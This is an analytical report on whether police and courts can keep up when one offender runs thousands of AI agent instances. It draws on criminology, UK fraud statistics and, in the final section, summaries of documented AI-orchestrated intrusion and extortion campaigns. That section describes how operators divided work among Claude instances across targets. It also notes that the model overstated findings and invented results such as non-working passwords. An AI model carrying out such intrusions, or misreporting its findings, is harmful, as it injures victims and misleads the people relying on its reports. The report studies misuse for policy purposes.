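# Enforcement capacity when one offender runs thousands of AI instances

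## Why a small police force is usually enough

Enforcement capacity is the number of cases that police, prosecutors and courts can each handle in a given time. In every country it is far smaller than the number of offences the population could commit if it chose to. Most states employ a few police officers for every thousand residents, and those officers also direct traffic, search for missing people and calm quarrels between neighbours. This is usually enough because most people obey the law most of the time, and the few who do not can commit only so many offences in a day.

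AI agents put that last condition in doubt. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so it can carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Each running copy of an agent is an instance, and many instances of the same model can run at once. An operator is the person or group that directs a set of instances and profits from what they do. A parallel offender is an operator who uses many instances to commit many offences at once. If one person can commit as many offences as thousands of people, can a system built for slow offenders still find that person and stop the offences, and can it grow fast enough to keep up?

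The usual measure of police success is the clearance rate, which is the share of recorded offences for which police identify and charge a suspect, or close the case in a comparable way. *The Effect of the Police on Crime* (1978) uses a narrower definition, in which only an arrest clears an offence. On either definition, the rate can fall because detectives do worse work or because there are more offences. A force that clears 200 of 1,000 burglaries has a rate of 20 per cent. If burglaries double and the force still clears 200, the rate drops to 10 per cent.

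### One burglary, stage by stage

Suppose a burglar forces a family's back door and takes a laptop, some jewellery and a bicycle. The case has to go through seven stages to reach a conviction.

Someone has to report the burglary, and many victims choose not to, for reasons that range from fear of retaliation to having no household insurance to claim on (Sherman, 1992, *Attacking Crime*). The police then decide how much effort the case deserves. Officers on shift are scarce and other calls compete for them, so a burglary with nobody hurt and no suspect in sight tends to rank low. Sherman writes that some American departments had begun to take such reports by telephone or to book a visit for the next day.

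If the case passes triage, an investigator looks for fingerprints, asks the neighbours, checks for camera footage and perhaps visits local pawnshops. This takes hours of skilled work and some luck, since a careful burglar leaves little evidence. A detective may notice that someone forced the back door and took jewellery at three other houses on the same bus route that month. Recognising that one offender committed separate offences is called case linkage, and combining the evidence can give police a good chance of solving four burglaries they had little hope of solving separately.

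Investigation aims at attribution, or finding out which person or group is behind an offence. More labour does not always help, because the obstacle is missing information. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats this lack of information as a large part of the reason for public enforcement. A burgled family, unlike the victim of a broken contract, does not know whom to sue. The state builds tools such as fingerprint databases because no private firm could recover their full benefit.

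After identifying a suspect, police still have to make the arrest. The suspect must be within reach, and the arrest may require force, which states seldom leave to private parties. Officers also don't arrest everyone they could. In a later review of research on policing, Sherman cites observations of thousands of encounters between police and suspects, in which officers chose not to arrest in most of the cases where they had legal grounds. A prosecutor then decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and the offence serious enough, to justify a charge. Unless the defendant pleads guilty, a court then has to find a judge, a room, a defence lawyer and a date when the witnesses will attend.

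The stage of enforcement with the least capacity limits how many cases the whole process can handle. If a city hires fifty detectives and no prosecutors, more cases will wait to be prosecuted. Polinsky and Shavell treat the probability of catching an offender as something the state can raise by spending more. This is reasonable over much of the range, but spending cannot produce evidence that does not exist, such as a fingerprint the burglar did not leave.

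Enforcement capacity changes slowly, so an offender's risk of conviction depends heavily on how many other people are offending. If a town can secure convictions for 100 burglaries a year, each burglary has a one-in-four chance of conviction when there are 400 and a one-in-forty chance when there are 4,000. In *When Brute Force Fails*, Kleiman (2005) compares offenders to prey animals that find safety in numbers, and argues that the lower risk attracts more offending, which lowers the risk again. The same town with the same police could therefore settle at a low rate of crime or a high one, and either would sustain itself. His model assumes that offenders weigh risks against gains, but he thinks many real offenders are too impulsive to do so, so the feedback is probably weaker in practice. Still, there is some evidence of a threshold. *The Effect of the Police on Crime* describes a Florida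 study by Tittle and Rowe, who found that places with higher clearance rates had less crime, but only where police cleared at least 30 per cent of reported offences.

Saturation occurs when offences exceed enforcement capacity, so that most are never investigated. A small force avoids it only while the number of offences is small. That number is the population multiplied by the share of people who offend and the number of offences each offender commits in a year. A small force therefore relies on three premises: most people comply, offenders are few, and each offender commits offences slowly. The first two are closely related but rest on different evidence. Evidence for the first concerns why ordinary people obey the law, while evidence for the second concerns how offending is distributed among those who do not.

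### Most people comply

*The Concept of Law* (1961), by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, gives the classic account of how compliance and force work together. Hart starts from the fact that people are roughly equal in strength. Nobody can dominate the rest alone for long, since even the strongest person has to sleep. Everyone therefore has reason to accept a system of mutual restraint, and most people can see that they do. Some, however, would gladly benefit from others' restraint while showing none themselves. If nothing happened to them, those who kept the rules would become their victims, and keeping the rules would begin to look foolish.

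For Hart, sanctions exist to assure people who obey willingly that they will not lose out to those who don't, and are not the normal motive for obedience. Rough equality between people also makes sanctions workable, because any group of wrongdoers is likely to be weaker than the people prepared to cooperate against it. Hart contrasts this with relations between states, which differ so much in power that organised sanctions cannot work in the same way. His argument therefore applies only where the uncooperative minority is also the weaker party.

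For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and interviewed about half of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering, drunk driving and shoplifting, and compared the answers with their opinions. People's own sense of right and wrong best predicted whether they complied. A belief that the police and courts were legitimate, and so entitled to obedience, made a further difference. The perceived chance of getting caught mattered much less. Legitimacy in turn depended more on whether people thought the authorities treated them fairly than on whether they had won their case.

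Those are self-reports about mostly minor offences from one city, and a telephone survey will not reach many active burglars. The broad finding has had some support since. Sherman's review reports modest but consistent evidence that disrespectful policing makes people less likely to obey the law. Tyler's account seems about right as an explanation of why a street of a hundred households produces no burglars in an average year.

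The Norwegian criminal lawyer Johannes Andenaes was less sure that morality alone could keep people law-abiding. *The General Preventive Effects of Punishment* (Andenaes 1966) lists three things that restrain a tempted person: moral inhibition, fear of what associates will think, and fear of punishment. The two fears are linked, he points out, because neighbours usually learn of a crime through the arrest and trial. He also thought it a mistake to talk about obedience in general. People who would never commit burglary felt quite differently about evading tax. *General Prevention* (Andenaes 1952) describes what happened in 1945, when Norway forced its citizens to register their bank accounts and securities. The registration showed that people in some districts had been declaring only a small percentage of their bank holdings to the tax office, and Andenaes concluded that nearly everyone who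 could evade tax without risk had done so.

Crime rose sharply in Denmark when the German occupation forces arrested the entire Danish police in September 1944. An unarmed watch corps replaced the police for the rest of the occupation, but it was of little use unless it caught someone in the act. Andenaes takes his figures from Jørgen Trolle, who headed the Copenhagen state prosecutor's office at the time and later wrote a book about those seven months. Copenhagen had ten robberies in all of 1939. By 1943, with the police still at work, wartime conditions had raised the figure to ten a month. After the arrests it passed a hundred a month and kept rising. Theft, measured by insurance claims, rose tenfold or more. Courts punished the few offenders who came before them much more harshly, but this did not offset the effect of losing the police.

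Robbery was thus more than a hundred times as common as before the war, but the loss of the police can account for only about a tenfold increase, since the war had already raised it twelvefold. Embezzlement and fraud do not seem to have increased notably. Andenaes explains that once such a crime comes to light, the victim generally knows who did it. Rape and other sex offences did not appear to rise much either. The crimes that rose sharply were therefore the profitable ones that a stranger could commit and then escape, where identifying the offender depends most on police work.

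Andenaes called the experiment imperfect and short. An occupied city in the last winter of a war is a poor model for other places, and nobody determined whether existing criminals were committing more robberies or new people had started robbing. Trolle believed that existing criminals acted first and that people of weaker character followed when they saw crimes go unpunished.

On 7 October 1969, Montreal's 3,800 police officers walked off the job for less than a day in a dispute over pay, and most of the city's firefighters joined them. Time's *City Without Cops* dates the first bank robbery to 11.20 that morning and reports six in all, along with more than 100 looted shops and twelve fires. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* lists seven bank robberies, over 30 armed holdups and more than 450 break-ins. Sherman cites a study that put bank robberies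 at 50 times the average and commercial burglaries at 14 times. The bank robbery multiple is less dramatic than it sounds because bank robberies were normally rare. If six or seven are 50 times the daily average, Montreal usually had about one a week, and a handful of gangs could have produced the whole increase.

There were other reasons for trouble that day. Separatists had been setting off bombs in the city for years, and the worst of the violence grew out of a taxi drivers' protest against a limousine company. The city also still had some protection, since provincial police, federal police and soldiers all deployed. Time's reporters blamed most of the damage on a fairly small band of thugs, militant students and separatists, with opportunists joining once the looting had begun. They wrote that ordinary citizens mainly took the chance to run red lights. This may be the most useful detail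 for the compliance premise. It is a journalist's impression and nobody counted, but it is what Hart and Tyler would lead one to expect.

Some police strikes have been quieter, and these attract less attention. Makinen and Takala (1980), in *1976 Police Strike in Finland*, found only small increases in violence, property crime and public disturbances. They suggested that a stable society, bitter cold, the Winter Olympics on television and the lack of organised crime ready to take advantage had kept the increases small. But Sherman, reading the same study, calls the rises in street fights and hospital admissions for assault substantial. Pfuhl (1983), in *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime*, compared FBI figures for 11 American cities and found no significant or systematic effect on reported burglary, robbery, larceny or car theft.

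Sherman dismisses Pfuhl's result because 89 per cent of the days in the "strike" periods had no strike. The objection is sound, but a tenfold jump in crime on the other 11 per cent of days would still have nearly doubled the total for the period. Dilution could therefore hide a moderate rise more easily than one as large as Copenhagen's. A large rise might still have gone unrecorded, because police on strike do not write down crimes. Sherman grants that none of the strike studies has a comparison group, and rests his case on the size of some of the jumps.

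My reading of this record would be too strong if it claimed a law of nature, but some of it seems safe.

When a city loses its police, most residents go on behaving much as they did before, at least for days or months. The minority who don't can determine how much crime there is, even if they are very few. Andenaes imagines a city of a million men who commit a hundred rapes a year. If legalizing rape raised the number to a thousand, the city would suffer a catastrophe, even though some 999,000 men would behave exactly as before and a psychologist might conclude that the law hardly mattered.

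### Offenders are few

In 1972 Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin published the best-known measurement of how unevenly crime is spread, a study of the police records of nearly 10,000 boys born in Philadelphia in 1945. *Early Precursors of Frequent Offending* reports that 6 per cent of the boys, or 18 per cent of those with any record, were responsible for 52 per cent of recorded juvenile offences. Each of these "chronic" offenders had at least five arrests. The same chapter describes a similar pattern in Racine, Wisconsin, where 7 per cent of a cohort of 1,300 children born in 1942 accounted for 51 per cent of police contacts up to the age of 32.

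About a third of the Philadelphia boys had some police contact before the age of 18, but few offended often. Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio (1990), in *Prevalence of Delinquency*, report that 16.2 per cent had committed one recorded offence, 12.4 per cent two to four, and 6.3 per cent five or more. The figures for a second cohort, born in 1958, were similar.

Police records reflect policing as well as crime, so some boys may have had long records partly because officers watched their streets more closely. But this bias would have to be very large to explain why one boy in sixteen had half of all recorded offences.

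This concentration helps a small force because detectives can get to know a few dozen names, and one arrest may prevent many burglaries. Kleiman's advice to concentrate enforcement on particular offenders, places and offences works only if the number of targets is manageable.

### Each offender is slow

Most offences never lead to an arrest, so arrest records can't show how many crimes an active criminal commits in a year. In the late 1970s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used its second inmate survey to collect questionnaires from nearly 2,200 men in the prisons and jails of California, Michigan and Texas about the crimes they had committed before they were locked up.

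*Rand Inmate Survey*, a reanalysis of inmates' answers about robbery and burglary, found that half the offenders committed five or fewer such crimes a year, while a small group may have committed several hundred. An average doesn't show this difference. Suppose that, out of a hundred burglars, 95 commit five burglaries a year each and five commit 300 each. Those five account for 1,500 of the 1,975 burglaries, about three quarters.

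Inmates may misremember or boast. People who offend often give the police more chances to catch them, so a survey of prisoners probably overstates how many crimes the typical thief commits. It also misses anyone skilful enough never to be caught. The most frequent offenders are hard to identify, too. *Varieties of Criminal Behavior* (Chaiken, Chaiken and Peterson, 1982) found that official arrest and conviction records did not distinguish them well from the rest. Heavy drug use, unstable employment and violence before the age of 16 were better indicators. Those are signs of a disordered life, and there is no particular reason to expect them in someone who commits crimes through software.

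The top of the range matters more here than the middle. The most active people in three large prison systems each committed several hundred crimes a year, or around one a day.

That ceiling has mostly physical causes. A burglar can be in only one house at a time. He has to travel there, watch the place, get in, carry the goods off and find a buyer. He sleeps, and he may be drunk, ill or in jail for part of the year. Every job exposes him to cameras, dogs and neighbours, so working faster raises his weekly risk of being caught.

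An offender can get around some of these limits by recruiting other people. Andenaes mentions the American gangster syndicates between the wars, which did so on a large scale. But accomplices want a share, they make mistakes, and each of them can testify. A prosecutor can offer the getaway driver a shorter sentence for naming the man who planned the robbery. A shortage of willing helpers can also limit a crime that is rarely punished. In 1956 a Norwegian committee estimated that there were about 7,000 illegal abortions a year, against roughly twenty convictions. Andenaes doubted that the threat of punishment deterred many of the women. He thought it worked by making it harder for them to find a doctor willing to take part.

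### The worry as an argument

An AI instance has none of these physical limits. It does not travel or sleep, it takes no share of the proceeds, and a prosecutor cannot offer it a deal. The operator can start another one for the price of the computing time. AI-run intrusions into computer networks have already shown that this is possible. The worry about enforcement can be set out in five steps.

1. The three premises hold for most human crime, online fraud being a partial exception already. Most people comply, frequent offenders are few and each of them is slow, so a small enforcement capacity is usually enough.
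2. Parallel instances remove the slowness. The number of offences an operator can commit depends on how many instances he can pay for and keep running, and no longer on his own hours.
3. Without slowness, it stops mattering that offenders are few. In a town of 100,000 adults where one in a hundred offends five times a year, the annual total is 5,000 offences. One operator with 1,000 instances, each completing one offence a day, gets there in five days.
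4. Investigation cannot grow to match. Detectives, prosecutors and judges take years to train, and every case uses up hours of their time, while an operator can copy an instance almost at once.
5. Offences therefore exceed enforcement capacity, most of them go uninvestigated, and enforcement fails.

The total still doubles within the week even if the other 99,999 adults in the town keep obeying the law for all the reasons Tyler gives.

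The argument has three weak points. Agents remove the limit of slowness only if they can complete a crime, including getting the money, without waiting for a person. The comparison with the town treats 5,000 offences by one operator as 5,000 separate problems, although a single arrest might end them all, and so many offences from one source might leave a pattern that a lone burglar would not. The claim about investigation assumes that people will keep doing the work and that a case has to end in court. Police can also use disruption, which means stopping an operation by removing its accounts, machines or money, whether or not they arrest anyone.

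## Where enforcement capacity already runs short

Even before AI agents existed, online fraud undermined the assumption that offenders work slowly. A fraudster does not have to travel to his victims, and he can send the same message to thousands of people for almost nothing. England and Wales publish figures on what happens to these offences after they are reported, which show how a police system designed for crimes like burglary copes with them.

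The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) estimates that fraud makes up 45 per cent of all crime and costs about £14 billion a year. That percentage comes from a survey of crimes against individuals, so it leaves out frauds against companies. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) reports the underlying figure as over 4 million frauds against individuals in the year to September 2025, affecting about one adult in fourteen. A separate survey suggests that UK businesses with more than one employee suffered another 6 million in twelve months.

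### From four million frauds to 5,530 charges

Victims reported fraud to a national centre called Action Fraud until December 2025, when a new service, Report Fraud, replaced it. Two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, supply about three quarters of recorded fraud offences. The National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, a unit of the City of London Police, reviews the reports and sends those with a workable lead to police forces for investigation. The figures below for recorded offences and later stages come from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*.

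| Stage | Frauds | Share of recorded frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated by survey, individuals only (year to September 2025) | over 4 million | |
| Recorded (year to March 2025) | 1,225,778 | 100% |
| Referred to a police force | 50,715 | 4.1% |
| Closed by police with an outcome of any kind | 42,847 | 3.5% |
| Charged or summonsed to court | 5,530 | 0.45% |

That is one charge for every 222 recorded frauds. For computer misuse, which covers hacking and malicious software, there were 61 charges and 55,576 recorded offences, or about one charge for every 900 offences. Both ratios are rough, because many of the year's charges concern frauds from earlier years and some agencies that investigate fraud do not have to report their results. But no plausible correction would bring the charge rate for fraud close to that for other crime. In the same year, 6.3 per cent of offences with a direct victim,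 such as theft and assault, had led to a charge by the time the figures came out.

These are still the newest official fraud figures. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) omits its usual fraud chapter while the City of London Police move to the new reporting system. It shows some improvement for other victim-based crime. Overall, 7.3 per cent of these offences led to a charge, with rates of 9.1 per cent for theft and 10.5 per cent for robbery. Police closed 69.4 per cent of thefts without identifying a suspect, and half of the thefts with an outcome received it within about a week. So ordinary theft isn't far from saturation either. Its charge rate is also well below the 30 per cent threshold in the Florida study, although a charge rate is a stricter measure than an arrest rate.

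Even if police ignored small frauds and concentrated on the serious ones, they would still face far more cases than the system currently brings to court. The Home Office's fraud strategy estimates that around 75,000 frauds in the year to March 2024 cost the victim £10,000 or more, nearly fourteen times the number of fraud charges a year later.

The United States has a similar volume problem. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which analyses complaints from the public and refers them to investigators, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, almost 3,000 a day, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Reported losses were $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than the year before. Complaints are unproven, and many victims never file one, so the true total could be well above or below the reported figure.

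The center labelled 22,364 of those complaints as related to AI, about 2 per cent of the total. They accounted for $893 million in losses, or roughly $40,000 each, about twice the average. The count is probably too low, since victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the messages. Even so, AI can't explain most of the losses. The largest source was cryptocurrency investment fraud, at $7.2 billion, which the FBI attributes largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to run the scams. Forced labour lets those organisations work faster than an individual offender could, and AI agents would be a cheaper way to do the same.

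### How few people work on it

In March 2021 the police forces of England and Wales had 866 economic crime officers, 0.64 per cent of the total workforce, according to a report by the Police Foundation, a think tank, cited in The Independent. Three forces had no dedicated fraud officers. Complex financial crimes get lower priority because they do not "bang, bleed or shout", a phrase repeated in Spotlight on Corruption's *Policing reform* (2026). Virgin Media O2, the phone company that commissioned the Police Foundation report, blamed a system designed in a different era more than any unwillingness among the police.

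Staffing has grown since then, though more slowly than offences. *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026) reports a law firm's analysis of official data, in which fraud and computer misuse offences rose by 88 per cent over five years and staff in cyber and economic crime roles by 31 per cent. The number of offences per full-time post rose from about 311 in 2020 to 448.

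The solicitors' ratio of 448 offences per investigator is a fair measure of unmet demand but a poor measure of how hard anyone is working. If they were counting the 1.28 million fraud and computer misuse offences recorded in the year to March 2025, the ratio implies about 2,900 posts. The bureau referred only 53,000 of those offences to forces, or about 18 a year for each post. Nobody outside the bureau looked at the rest.

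Funding for many more posts seems unlikely. The government has funded a National Fraud Squad with 500 posts, 400 of them new, according to a UK government evaluation. But according to the National Audit Office's *Police productivity* (2025), the government expects total police funding to grow by only 1.7 per cent a year above inflation until 2028-29. At that rate, the budget would take about 40 years to double in real terms. An 88 per cent rise in recorded fraud over five years averages 13 or 14 per cent a year, though growth has not been steady and was only 1 per cent in the year to March 2025.

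### Finding the scarcest stage

Enforcement capacity can expand quickly at one stage and hardly at all at the next. In the first half of 2026, the average time to review a report and update the victim fell from 37 days to five, according to Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends*. More than 180,000 victims received an outcome, which could be an explanation of why police had closed the case. Faster triage gives victims quicker answers and investigators fresher leads, but it leads to more charges only if the later stages can keep up.

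The previous year's figures suggest that investigators could not keep up with the rise in referrals. Fraud referrals to police forces doubled, from 24,870 offences to 50,715, while the number that forces closed rose by 3 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because most of the extra referrals went to the Metropolitan Police in London, including what the Home Office calls a very large case, and that force also had trouble submitting its results. The City of London Police had an unusual year too. Outside these two forces, referrals rose by 21 per cent and closures by less than 3 per cent. One year of figures can't settle the matter, since a fraud investigation can easily take longer than that, but the pattern is what one would expect if investigation were the stage most short of capacity.

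Police had not identified a suspect in 14,598 of the fraud cases that forces closed. In another 18,484 they had a suspect but could not proceed because the evidence was too weak or the victim did not support further action. Only 5,530 ended in a charge, so even when police had a suspect, they were over three times as likely to drop the case for one of those two reasons as to bring a charge.

Most of these cases had passed the bureau's test for a workable lead, so they were the more promising ones. Among all recorded frauds, the main obstacle is probably the lack of a lead. The Home Office says that fraudsters often work in gangs from abroad, and that anonymous online offences leave little tangible evidence such as camera footage. According to its fraud strategy, over two thirds of cases have an international element, which can put both the suspect and the records out of a local detective's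 reach.

### Twenty thousand devices

Cases also wait for phones and computers to be examined. Paul Gibson, the chief constable who leads on forensic science for the police chiefs' council, told a hearing recorded in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic science* (2025) that almost every investigation now involves digital forensics. The committee's *Rebuilding forensic science for criminal justice* (February 2026) found a backlog of over 20,000 devices in England and Wales, which it said "has not shrunk in years" in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly. ITV News' *Reporting the case is my biggest regret* (2026) describes the number as nearly constant since 2019.

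A constant backlog is weak evidence of a capacity crisis, because its size alone doesn't show whether the delay is tolerable or disastrous. If the queue is about as long as it was in 2019, devices must have been leaving it about as fast as they joined. The average wait equals the number of devices waiting divided by the number examined per year. With 20,000 devices waiting, the delay would be about ten weeks at 100,000 examinations a year and twelve months at 20,000 a year.

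Forces also start counting devices at different points after seizure, so an unknown number are waiting outside the official queue. Jayne Meir, the police lead for digital forensics, told the committee that weeks can pass between an officer seizing a phone and a forensic unit receiving it, because the investigator first has to decide which devices matter. If a prosecutor asks for a device later, the gap may be months. Officers may also have learned not to submit devices that their unit is unlikely to examine, which would keep the queue steady while the unmet need grew.

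The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that examinations were taking up to two years in some forces and that some investigators had up to 54 active cases, according to The Independent. Entrepreneur UK's *Why the Digital Evidence Backlog Is Becoming a Crisis for Policing* repeats these findings in a profile of a man who sells software for sorting evidence. The figures are maximums, so they show the worst cases rather than the typical force or caseload. An investigator with 54 cases open all year and about 220 working days can give each case about four days.

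Delays also grow faster than workload as a unit nears capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, where devices arrive at random and take varying times to examine, the average time from arrival to completion is one divided by the spare capacity. A unit that can examine 100 devices a month and receives 90 has a spare capacity of ten, so each device takes an average of a tenth of a month, or three days. If the unit receives 99, the average rises to a month, and if it receives 101, the queue keeps growing. Real units let urgent cases jump ahead, which protects those cases but makes the rest wait longer. A rise in demand of only a few per cent could therefore cause serious delays at a unit that is already nearly full.

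Buying more equipment does not immediately create more capacity. Meir explained that new phones, tools and techniques can raise problems of accreditation, the process that shows a court the evidence is reliable. The amount of evidence in each case is also growing. The profile in Entrepreneur UK describes single investigations with 200,000 messages or 20,000 videos, which two officers might spend months reviewing. Even if thousands of offences by one operator could become a single case with one suspect to arrest, somebody would still have to examine the machines and establish what the suspect did with them, though software may take over some of the reading.

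### Would more detectives solve more crimes?

A heavy caseload lowers the clearance rate only if detectives would have solved more crimes with more time. One view is that they would, because they drop cases they could have cleared. The rival view is that staffing makes little difference, because whether a crime can be solved is mostly settled from the start by whether there was a witness, a camera or a traceable payment.

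Home Office figures show that in the year to March 2025 police brought charges in 29.2 per cent of weapons possession offences and 18.6 per cent of drug offences, but only 7.3 per cent of thefts. The same forces and prosecutors handled all of them. Officers who find an illegal knife have usually found its owner too, but a stolen bicycle gives them no suspect. Differences this large probably have more to do with how solvable the crimes are from the information police start with than with the hours they spend afterwards.

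Robbery figures offer some support for the other side. Police brought charges in 17.6 per cent of robberies involving a firearm and 7.5 per cent of those without one. They presumably work harder when the robber has a gun. But the two kinds of robbery may differ in other ways, such as how often a camera was running, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of effort.

Persistence seems to matter for some crimes. Of the 55,685 rapes that police in England and Wales recorded in 2020-21, 841 (1.5 per cent) had led to a charge by the end of that year, and 3,030 (5.4 per cent) had by March 2025. Police who had to close every case within a few months would have lost most of those charges. Part of the wait may have been for overdue forensic work or a prosecutor's decision, in which case extra detectives would help less than extra capacity at those stages.

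Solvability alone does not easily explain the changes over time. The share of victim-based crimes leading to a charge fell from 11.1 per cent in the year to March 2016 to 4.6 per cent in the year to March 2022, and has since recovered to 7.3 per cent. Crimes did not become less than half as solvable in six years and then more solvable again, although changes in the mix of offences, and in what police record, could account for some of the movement. The rise in robbery charges is also hard to explain if enforcement capacity is fixed. Recorded robberies rose by 10.2 per cent in the year to March 2026. If the number of charges had stayed the same, the charge rate would have fallen from 7.5 to 6.8 per cent. Instead it rose to 10.5 per cent, which implies about half as many charges again. Police can evidently find more capacity for a crime they care about, at least for a year, though the figures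 don't show whether other work suffered.

Fraud enforcement shows that selecting cases better can produce many more charges from roughly the same number of closed cases. In the year to March 2025 the bureau changed how it chose which reports to refer. Forces closed only 3 per cent more fraud cases than the year before, but charges rose by 49 per cent and the number of cases closed without a suspect fell by 23 per cent. The Home Office attributes that fall to the new criteria. Investigators now seem to spend less time on hopeless cases.

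This gain is real and inexpensive, but once every referred case has a good lead, further improvement has to come from more investigators or better evidence. Even after the 49 per cent rise, police brought only one charge for every 222 recorded frauds.

Both views have some merit, and they have different implications for a parallel offender. If police lack hours, each additional offence they investigate takes time from another. If they lack leads, most additional offences will stop at triage and take almost no detective time. Suppose AI agents doubled recorded fraud overnight without leaving any new leads. The charge rate would fall from one in 222 to one in 444. A fraudster would hardly notice, since his risk was already tiny, and the safety in numbers that Kleiman describes would add little. The harm would come from having twice as many victims.

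Central screening also protects the rest of police work, because an unpromising fraud report stops at the bureau and does not delay the response to a burglary. Other offences an agent could commit are not screened this way. Officers may have to treat a threat of violence as genuine until they know otherwise, and a thousand threats in an afternoon would compete with every other call for their time.

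## What one operator with many instances has done so far

Criminals found ways to commit many offences at once long before AI agents existed. They recruited gangs, and later they infected thousands of computers and ran the same program on all of them. An offender who runs many AI instances can resemble a gang, a network of infected computers, or a lone hacker with unusually good software. Unlike any of these, he can have separate judgements made at the same time without separate people to make them. A judgement here means choosing the next step based on the result of the last, as a burglar does when he finds the back door bolted and tries a window.

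### Gangs, botnets and better tools

A gang of ten can burgle ten houses in one night, with each member adapting to the house he is in, but any of them may defect or testify. One offender running many AI instances can carry out ten break-ins at once without accomplices.

A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. It can send a million emails in an hour, but every machine runs the same fixed script. When a victim writes back to ask why the bank needs her password, a person has to reply, so the criminal's time still limits how many people he can deceive.

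Many criminals ask an AI model for a program or a letter and then use it themselves. This speeds up one step of a lone offender's work, much as a drill that opens any lock would let a burglar rob more houses in a night, but still only one at a time.

Real operations are hard to classify because an operator may employ a few people, run fixed scripts for the easy steps and leave only the middle of the job to agents. It helps to compare them by how many decisions are made at once and how many of the important ones still need a person.

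### Seven operations

Most of the documented cases come from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models and a coding agent, Claude Code. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers an extortion campaign, and *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese group that the company labels GTG-1002. Four more cases below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. The firewall case comes from *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), published by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business.

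| Operator | Reach | Time | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | potentially 17 or more organisations | about a month in 2025 | directed the operation |
| GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group | about 30 targets, a handful of break-ins | under way in mid-September 2025 | chose targets and approved the main steps |
| Firewall intruder, one person or a small group | over 600 devices in more than 55 countries | 11 January to 18 February 2026 | ran the tools and decided where to go further |
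| Russian espionage group | more than 20 target organisations | between December 2025 and August 2026 | chose targets and adjusted the automated workflows |
| Affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | credentials from more than 40 corporate tenants | about 34 hours | very little |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targets, at least 14 break-ins | about a month in spring 2026 | set the agents' tasks |
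| Dating-app studio | at least 25,000 people | two weeks in April 2026 | video calls and social media follows |

The figures for reach measure very different things, from organisations that a group merely scouted to people who exchanged messages with a fake profile, so they can't be added up. Only some of them count completed crimes.

The extortionist demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 from victims who included healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code helped decide which data to take and analysed stolen accounts to work out how much to ask for. Anthropic concluded that one operator could now have the impact of a whole criminal team. But the extortionist may have attacked his victims one after another. A simulated session summary that Anthropic published to illustrate the case includes an instruction to move to the next victim once the current one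 is finished. He attacked seventeen organisations in a month, or about one every two days, which is slower than the busiest burglars in the RAND survey. The number of offences was therefore not unusual, although each did far more harm than a burglary and would take much more work to investigate.

GTG-1002 is a clearer case of parallel work. Claude instances scouted several targets at once and kept a separate record for each, so they could resume days later where they had stopped. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. People chose the targets and gave permission for certain steps, such as breaking into a system or using stolen passwords to get further in.

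The remaining share of human work limits how many targets one person can handle. If Anthropic's percentages correspond to hours of work, a person who must do a fifth of the work on every target can handle at most five times as many targets as he could without AI, however many instances he runs. If he must do a tenth, the limit is ten times as many. In general, the limit is 1/*h* times as many, where *h* is the share of the work that only a person can do. Cutting that share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would therefore raise the limit from ten times to a hundred.

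Anthropic's examples of single stages suggest that one person could supervise somewhat more intrusions. In one example, an agent works for one to four hours, and a person then spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. At ten minutes for every four hours, one reviewer could keep 24 intrusions going if he did nothing else. But those timings leave out the work of choosing targets and dealing with mistakes. Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally invented results, including passwords that did not work, so the group had to check its claims. The operators' own hours therefore still mattered, contrary to the assumption behind the worry about enforcement, though each hour seems to have accomplished perhaps five or ten times as much as it otherwise would have.

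The Russian group belongs somewhere between a team with good tools and a parallel offender. People mostly stepped in to refine the workflows, and some collection jobs ran on a schedule with nobody involved, but Anthropic also says a human made each targeting decision. Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations, including some that the group only scouted or planned to attack. The group took mail from at least eight.

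The ShinyHunters affiliate took credentials for 40 tenants, each one company's walled-off area in a shared cloud service, in a day and a half. It had first broken into a software supplier that many companies used, so the theft seems closer to robbing a letting agent of the keys to 40 flats than to committing 40 burglaries. Anthropic's figure counts the companies whose credentials the affiliate took, and it may have entered fewer. The affiliate also extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the supplier's customers. AI agents did nearly all the work, but the number of victims probably owes as much to the choice of target as to the number of instances.

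Of the seven, the hacktivist most closely resembles the lone offender this report is concerned with. Anthropic attributes the whole campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks to one person. Subordinate AI agents scouted the targets and checked each other's findings, and he broke into a third of the organisations on his list. His rate of fourteen break-ins in a month was still roughly the same as the extortionist's.

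Two further cases from the same report show how many organisations one person or group can target. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days. He found an approach that worked on one and repeated it with slight changes for each of the others. A fixed script could not have made those changes, though they did not require much judgement. He wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and never got it. A Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, targeted roughly fifty organisations, using a lead agent to divide the work among many others. Its automated scouting covered several continents, but the operators, who evidently had more leads than they had time to pursue, did hands-on work only against victims inside China.

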